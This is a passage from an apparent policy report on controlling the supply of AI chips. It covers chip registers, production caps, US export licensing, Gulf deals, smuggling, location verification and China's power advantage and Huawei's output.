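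Sastry and colleagues go further and propose an international chip register. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The packaging plant is the natural place to assign the identifier, but a register that started there would have missed Huawei's TSMC chips, which Huawei got as dies before packaging. To close that gap, foundries would also have to report every die they sent to an outside packager.

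Chinese packagers are another gap. Tongfu holds a permanent licence to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer at plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* concludes that current American rules can't restrict this licence. Tongfu would still need processors and HBM, which is a reason to count those as well.

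Barnett bases a plan for restraining AI on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Governments would track chip production closely so that new chips went only to monitored data centres. Rival states would have to trust one another's counts, so they would probably need inspectors inside the fabs and packaging plants. Chipmakers would worry about their trade secrets, although inspectors would learn much less from counting sealed trays of chips than from watching the machines.

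### Production caps

Counting would also allow the yearly production cap that Sastry and colleagues discuss. Capping the number of chips would lead designers to make each one bigger, and capping wafers would also restrict phones and ordinary computers. A cap on the combined processing speed of the AI chips shipped would avoid both problems, though officials would have to check each new design.

A cap on output would raise prices, which might make up for some of the sales TSMC and Nvidia lost. Higher prices would also reward anyone who built a fab outside the agreement. China already wants to do that, and a cap that covered Taiwan, South Korea and the United States but not China would help it catch up. The cap would last longest if governments combined it with controls on chipmaking tools, which make it slower to build a fab outside the agreement.

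### Deciding who is served first

Someone always decides who gets scarce chips, and TSMC now does so through prices, long-term contracts and its preference for reliable customers. Researchers do badly under this system. CNAS points out that Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists access to computing, while the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year. CNAS wants Congress to spend much more.

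CNAS also wants the United States and its allies to be supplied before China. American policy already includes a weak version of this. When BIS allowed sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, it required exporters to certify that the sales wouldn't divert manufacturing capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise this, because the H200 uses the same limited supplies of wafers, HBM and packaging as newer chips. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up the H200 sales, Nvidia switched some of its TSMC capacity to Rubin chips for American customers.

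A government could set priorities more directly. The Defense Production Act lets the American president put defence-related orders at the front of a factory's queue. That could work at TSMC's Arizona fab, which makes 4-nanometre chips, but most of the company's advanced production is in Taiwan, where the Act doesn't apply. Memory and wafer capacity is also often committed under long contracts, so moving one customer forward means breaking a commitment to another.

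### What Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can withhold

The United States can write rules for foreign factories, but the factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose governments have the authority to inspect them. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply either one. Taiwan could refuse to help with a cap that cost its largest company money, but refusing would be hard because Taiwan depends on American weapons.

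South Korea's position is strongest in memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, and Micron is the only American supplier. But both Korean companies have large memory factories in China, which gives Beijing a way to punish them. Electronic Times reports concern in South Korea that the November rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and the country's packagers. Six of those packagers are on the American approved list.

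Japan makes many of the materials used in chips and chipmaking. Nearly every advanced processor sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the machine, and the Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes almost all of the insulating film inside these boards. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean chip factories kept running while companies found other suppliers and the South Korean government paid for domestic production. Japan lifted the last restrictions in 2023.

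Helium is another possible chokepoint. Fabs use it to cool wafers and detect leaks, and the United States and Qatar produce most of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas. It is hard to store for long, so a supply interruption would affect fabs quickly. But fabs can recycle some of their helium, and would probably outbid most other users for the rest of what they need.

### China's answer with rare earths

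China refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and polishing compounds for chipmaking. In October 2025 it announced a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have reviewed licences for uses in chips at 14 nanometres and below case by case.

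The two governments reached a trade truce within weeks. China suspended its rule for a year, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own at least half of. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links this extension to the truce. The United States has therefore lacked a tool against some front companies, partly because China can withhold rare earths.

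The November 2026 foundry rule tested the truce again, and China has threatened to retaliate. Rare earths are most useful to China as a threat, because chipmakers need only small amounts and can stockpile them, and a long embargo would encourage other countries to build refineries. CNAS wants Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip supply chains, to coordinate that investment so that allies don't all pay for the same projects and neglect less visible materials. New refineries take years to build, so a government planning a strict control on fabs would need to build up stocks first.

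## Controlling who receives finished chips

Once AI chips leave the packaging plant, a government can still decide which countries and companies get them. The United States does this with export licences, and its foreign direct product rule extends the licensing requirement to chips made in Taiwan.

### How an export licence works

An export of AI chips goes through five steps:

1. The exporter classifies the product. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists the main categories, which are numbered 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The category depends largely on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.
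2. The exporter checks the destination. Some countries need a licence for any advanced AI chip.
3. The exporter checks the buyer, its parent company and the intended use. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.
4. BIS reviews the application with other departments. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a duty to report.
5. After delivery, officials can ask for records or visit the site, if the host government lets them.

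BIS can also approve a buyer in advance. Since October 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, data centres in certain countries have been able to apply for "validated end-user" status. American companies can ship to approved centres without a separate licence for each shipment. This suits large operators, who can spread the cost of meeting the security requirements over many shipments.

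### The H20 and H200 decisions

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised the rule, which at first covered only chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded to the first version with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. CSIS counts about 790,000 of them among China's AI chips.

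The October 2023 revision changed the performance limits and required a licence to export controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going (*Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's TPP but slightly faster memory. Memory speed often limits inference, so the H20 was better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

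In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales there. In August the government agreed to issue licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the United States taking 25 per cent. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January, replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse such sales with case-by-case review. Its conditions include a cap on sales of each chip to China and Macau, set at half the number that American customers receive. Chinese buyers must also screen their users to prevent people who can't legally buy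 the chips from accessing them remotely.

These decisions affect a large part of China's supply. CSIS projected that China would have roughly 4.6 million AI processors by the end of 2025, including about 2.7 million that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. CSIS did not count smuggled chips, and its projection probably overstates the legal total because it assumed that H20 deliveries would go ahead.

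### The rule now in force

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores licence requirements for three groups of countries that BIS considers risky, which include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

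The rule has also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023. Exporters became unsure whether this was still true after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied.

BIS mentions import restrictions and new licence requirements as possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. This threat gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to police its data centres, but it also relies on foreign officials to enforce a rule they had no part in writing.

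### When an export costs the seller's country something

Plentiful power strengthens the case against exporting AI chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of chips but only enough powered sites for 66. Its companies could export the other 34 without reducing domestic computing. If electricity and sites became plentiful, the country could use all 100 units, so exporting 34 would cut its computing to 66.

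CNAS argues that, because of the chip shortage in 2026, every chip sold to China already meant one fewer for the United States and its allies. Its main example is from March 2026, when Nvidia switched TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin after sales to China stalled. OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered Rubin chips. Someone familiar with the decision said that Nvidia had to concentrate on "what it can achieve with certainty".

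The example shows that the two chips compete, but not necessarily one for one. Nvidia makes the H200 on an older TSMC process than Rubin, so cancelling an H200 doesn't directly free space for a Rubin chip. But both need HBM and advanced packaging, and TSMC can convert some of its older lines. How much each H200 reduces the supply of chips to American buyers therefore depends on which of these is scarcest at the time.

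Supporters of limited chip sales to China say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of it for another brand, and every Nvidia sale takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker. CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on domestic chips and that hardware sales alone don't create lasting dependence. It adds that the chips would help China build AI services that compete with American ones in other countries.

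The H20 case supports CNAS on this point. When the United States allowed sales again, Chinese officials discouraged purchases, presumably because they didn't want China to depend on American chips. The argument that exports create dependence is more convincing for countries that have no chip industry to protect.

CNAS also wants the United States to keep exporting to allies. Most chips sent abroad go to data centres that American companies are building, so those companies still decide how to use them. CNAS warns that if such exports were restricted, AI could again be limited by the number of sites with power. That warning would no longer apply if the United States had enough power.

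### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have energy and a lot of money to invest, but they don't make AI chips. Both need American licences to import them, so their cases show what a government can ask for in return for granting a licence.

G42, the UAE's largest AI company, once used Huawei equipment but agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

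Approvals came more slowly and were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met the department's security and reporting requirements. Microsoft disclosed the same month what it had already delivered to its own data centres in the UAE.

| Stage | Amount | Approximate H100-equivalents |
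|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE | 1.25 million a year |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | 90,000 each |
| New Microsoft licences, September 2025 | Equal to 60,400 A100s | 20,000 |
| Microsoft's earlier deliveries | Equal to 21,500 A100s | 7,000 |

In the last column, a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s and an H100 as three A100s. Microsoft's earlier deliveries came to less than 1 per cent of the computing power at Abilene. At 2 kilowatts each, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the planned campus's power. American law keeps licence information confidential, and outsiders mostly learn of deliveries when the companies announce them.

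This gap gives the United States leverage, because it can release chips in stages and stop if the buyer breaks a condition. The leverage is weaker once the chips are running, since G42 could keep using them even if the United States refused the next shipment.

Plentiful electricity in the United States would weaken the Gulf's bargaining position. In 2025 an American company short of power at home had a good reason to build in Abu Dhabi. With enough power at home, it would need another reason, such as Gulf customers or Gulf money. Washington could then demand stricter conditions for exporting chips to the Gulf, or keep the chips in the United States.

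### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade to conclude that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months.

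More than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they were all H100s, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server, that would be roughly 1.1 million chips. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 1.5 GW would correspond to nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate would need only about 0.2 GW. But that estimate covers a single year, while the SemiAnalysis figure appears to be a running total, so the two may conflict less than they seem to.

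Smugglers generally buy through a company in a country that faces fewer restrictions, then ship the chips onward or resell them. Court cases reveal only part of this trade. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited NBC. A gigawatt of servers costs perhaps $25 billion to $38 billion, so this case could involve 65 to 100 megawatts, or around a twentieth of SemiAnalysis' total.

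Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Lawmakers are asking whether American officials mishandled the case, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

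BIS has few people to check where chips end up. In 2025 a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. One officer can't visit every data centre there that imports AI chips, and a visit only confirms that the chips were there that day.

Smuggling is also more profitable when chips are scarce. Plentiful electricity would add to the incentive, because buyers could run every smuggled chip they could get. CNAS wants the United States to spend more on enforcement for this reason, and to use technology that makes tracking cheaper.

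### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The round-trip time therefore sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

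maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to respond. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which makes the real minimum closer to 20 milliseconds.

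Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might only mean that the network is busy. Using several servers narrows down the location. The method is good at showing that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to get an answer in under a millisecond to rule out the chip being in China.

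Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also defeat the method by having another device respond in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond at all, although the missing response would at least show officials which chip to investigate. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill allows for inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A location signal that relies on a signed reply from the chip is hard to fake, whereas a company statement adds little to the paperwork that smugglers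 already falsify.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date could arrange for the right chips to be there. Rehman also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the tracking requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, companies could still be exporting chips without any tracking in late 2027.

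The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company already offers customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Three security companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill also have a commercial interest, because they are developing location-tracking technology.

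Like the MATCH Act, the bill may pass as part of the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add both to the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of AI chips to China. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) explains that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress had not settled the final text by early December.

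### Renting chips from abroad

A company can use chips it doesn't own. A Chinese AI laboratory can rent processors in Malaysia, send its data there and download the trained model without moving any hardware across a border. Export controls originally applied to moving chips, so much of this remote use was legal.

The November 2026 rule closes most of that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must apply for the licence.

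"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or at several linked ones. Dividing by an H100's TPP gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That limit is low, since 760 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed would need about seven years to perform the 10^26 operations of a recent frontier training run. The rule therefore covers smaller training runs and a good deal of inference. A laboratory could still try to rent small amounts from several unconnected providers, but combining them for a large training run would be hard.

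The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so regulators would have to inspect customers' workloads to check whether the exemption applies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The early effects look substantial. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. By Patel's figures, that is more than a year's rent on a gigawatt of AI computing. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and run their models overseas, though running them there would also need a licence above the threshold.

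Some rentals may be worth allowing, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes and keeps records of how much computing each one uses, whereas a government can't recall a chip it has allowed a company to sell to China. A Chinese company that rents its chips abroad also depends more on American technology than one that owns them. But a laboratory keeps any model it has trained on rented chips, so cutting it off after a training run has finished achieves very little.

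### Applying the five questions

Export licences give the most control before chips are delivered. The table compares chips awaiting export, chips already abroad and rented computing, assuming that electricity is plentiful.

| Question | Chips awaiting export | Chips already abroad | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Yes, while fabs and memory companies can't meet demand | Yes | Yes, since it uses the same chips |
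| Do few parties hold it? | Yes: five designers account for most of the supply | No: owners are scattered across many countries | Partly: a few large cloud companies and many small ones |
| Can users substitute something else? | Older, Chinese or rented chips | New or rented chips | Another provider, or chips of their own |
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes, from production and shipping records | Poorly, without inspections or location checks | Only with the provider's records |
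| How soon does denial work, and for how long? | At once for new supply, but existing chips run for years | Slowly, because officials must first find the chips | Within minutes, until the user finds another provider |

Plentiful electricity matters most for how soon losing a licence slows a buyer's growth. A buyer with chips in storage can keep expanding for months afterwards if it has the electricity to run them. Without stored chips, it stops growing immediately but keeps its existing computing capacity, so it falls behind only as fast as other countries add chips.

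## When cheap power makes up for weaker chips: the case of China

Export controls leave China with chips that do less computing per watt than the best foreign ones. How much this holds China back depends on whether it is short of power.

Suppose a weaker chip needs 2.5 times as much energy for each operation as a stronger one. A company limited to 1 GW would get 40 per cent as much computing from the weaker chips (1 ÷ 2.5). A company with unlimited power could get the same amount of computing by building a 2.5 GW site, though it would pay for a larger site and more electricity.

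The figures below are illustrative. They assume electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour, $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, cooling and power equipment, and the same chip cost per unit of computing.

| | Efficient chips | Weaker chips, power capped | Weaker chips, plentiful power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 GW | 1 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Computing | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Electricity over five years | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
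| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $12 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |

With plentiful power, using the weaker chips adds about $23 billion over five years to the cost of a site that would otherwise cost about $53 billion. That is a large increase, but a government or a large company could pay it. Under a power cap, the owner can't make up for the lost computing by spending more.

### Controls on quality and controls on quantity

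Plentiful power therefore weakens controls that lower the quality of a country's chips. For example, American performance limits led Nvidia to design the H20, but a buyer with spare power could use about seven H20s in place of each H100, at nearly four times the electricity. Controls on the number of chips remain effective, because extra electricity is no use without chips to run.

Chip quality still matters when power is plentiful, because weaker chips use more of the other scarce inputs. If each chip does half as much computing, a company needs twice as many, and each one needs its own memory and packaging.

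Epoch AI estimated the size of this effect by comparing Nvidia with Huawei if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing (73 × 2.7). By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing, and cheap electricity would not narrow that gap.

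The ban on EUV machines limits how many transistors SMIC can fit on each wafer, so China gets less computing from each wafer as well as from each watt.

### China's electricity

China is the closest real example of a country with weaker chips and plenty of power. Its National Energy Administration reported that generating capacity grew by about 430 GW in 2024 and by more than 500 GW in 2025. The United States added roughly 50 GW a year. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's build-out could help it narrow the gap in AI.

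Most of the new capacity is wind and solar, which produce well below their rated output on average. Even if they averaged a fifth of that output, 500 GW of new plants would supply 100 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11 per cent measured in gigawatts, which would be a little over 3 GW at the end of 2025. Factories, vehicles and air conditioners take much of the new supply, but AI would need only a small part of it.

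China also subsidises the electricity that its less efficient chips use. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres with Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips didn't qualify. Technology companies had complained about the cost of running the less efficient domestic chips. The subsidised price was about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an American industrial average of about 9.1 cents. At those prices, a chip in China that uses 2.5 times as much energy as one in America still costs about 1.5 times as much to power.

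Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has almost the same efficiency as the weaker chips in the table. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 38 per cent of Abilene's figure. At the subsidised price, the site's electricity would cost about $83 million a year. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $6.4 billion, but Epoch's estimates come to about $38 billion per gigawatt at every stage of construction, so they probably reflect a standard rate rather than what Huawei paid.

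Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). At Horinger's efficiency, a site would need about 2.4 GW to match Colossus 2, which China could probably supply. But the site would also need chips equivalent to nearly 1.2 million H100s, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

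### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks to work as one system. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which puts 72 chips in one rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
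| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 terabytes a second | 576 terabytes a second |
| Power | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's system does 1.7 times as much computing with more than five times as many chips and nearly four times the power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Some of that energy powers the optical links between racks, which means Huawei is also using electricity to make up for spreading its computing over more chips.

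Later systems are much larger, including one with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips that Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu has conceded that a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip, but says the company's largest systems are the most powerful in the world. IEEE ComSoc points to their power consumption as another weakness.

The energy penalty could become much larger. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin systems deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. If that held for all kinds of work, a CloudMatrix would use about 12 times as much energy as a Rubin system for the same computing. Matching 1 GW of Rubin systems would then take about 12 GW, and the electricity would cost more than $7 billion a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. This comparison overstates the future gap if Huawei's chips also become more efficient.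 But cheap power makes up for a moderate efficiency gap far more easily than for a very large one.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei would produce at most 6 per cent as much.

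DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese companies together will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13 per cent of the world market, and that Huawei will have more than half of the Chinese market. The 13 per cent figure makes China look stronger than Epoch AI's figure does, partly because it covers more companies and partly because it counts weak and strong chips equally.

At the other extreme, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, under which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 production would be nearly four times Nvidia's. The Council must be starting from a much lower figure for Huawei or expecting very rapid growth at Nvidia.

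Huawei's revenue offers another rough check. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Divided among 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, well below the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's best chip. Either most Ascends are much cheaper than that, or Huawei will sell fewer than Epoch AI expects. Huawei also keeps some chips for its own data centres.

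SMIC's wafer supply is probably not the main limit on Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in 2025 that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to get millions of Ascend dies, while SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei had also obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

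HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects those to run out in 2026. It breaks down Huawei's production for the year by the memory each chip uses:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
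| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Epoch last updated it in September. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

China's chip production should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory company, to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equal to 12 to 18 million H100s in an optimistic scenario for 2030. Those chips would need 30 to 45 GW if they matched the roughly 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Horinger in 2028. A country short of electricity would struggle to use them,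 so China's power surplus may matter more around 2030 than it does now.

### China's share of the world's computing

Estimates of China's share differ because researchers count different things.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to track where chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* covers only known clusters, and CSIS counted chips without adjusting for their performance.

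| Estimate | What it measures | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power delivered since 2022 | About 10%, against 72% for the United States |
| Europe 2031 | Power needed by the chips | About 11% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | 15% |
| CSIS, projection for the end of 2025 | Chips in China and the United States | 24% of the two countries' total |

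China's share is largest when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are weak. The most recent estimate of its share fits other evidence well. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of around 2 million, or 10 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. The true share may be higher, because data on Chinese clusters include only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds, as the Federal Reserve (2026) warns.

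CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the leading American labs. With 2 million H100-equivalents, China could in principle build a site as large as Colossus 2, but it would have to take more than half of its AI chips from their current users.

It is hard to tell how much cheap electricity has helped, because too much else changed. Between late 2024 and 2026, the US changed its rules on HBM and the H20, local governments in China subsidised electricity for domestic chips, and Huawei used up its stockpiles. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, so part of the shortage is China's own choice.

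China's experience shows that spare power alone is not enough to catch up. To measure how much the power helps, researchers would need to compare China with a country that had the same chips but too little electricity, and no such country exists.

### What Chinese developers say and use

Chinese developers mostly complain about chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year, partly because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

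The complaints continued in January 2026, when Chinese technology leaders lowered expectations, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while American companies could devote far more to research. In September, Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

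Developers still seem to prefer Nvidia's chips for their most ambitious training. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In February 2026 Reuters quoted an American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blames unreliable and poorly documented software for much of the reluctance to use Chinese chips.

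Some developers have trained models on Chinese chips. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascends. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter language model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

Chinese chips can plausibly supply enough computing to train large models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 40 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 7 × 10^24 operations. If each chip sustained 10^14 operations a second, 50,000 of them would finish in about 17 days. A frontier run of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster nearly eight months, so developers need far more of these chips to keep up with the frontier.

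DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Large orders like this leave few of Huawei's best chips for other buyers.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Running a model is easier than training one because it doesn't need tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

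### Would cheap electricity draw data centres to China?

Some critics of export controls argue that cheap electricity would eventually draw data centres to China even if Chinese chips remained inferior. They say that, at least for inference, a chip that is a quarter as efficient is still worth using if electricity costs less than a quarter of the Western price. Users can be anywhere, because answers travel quickly over fibre-optic cable.

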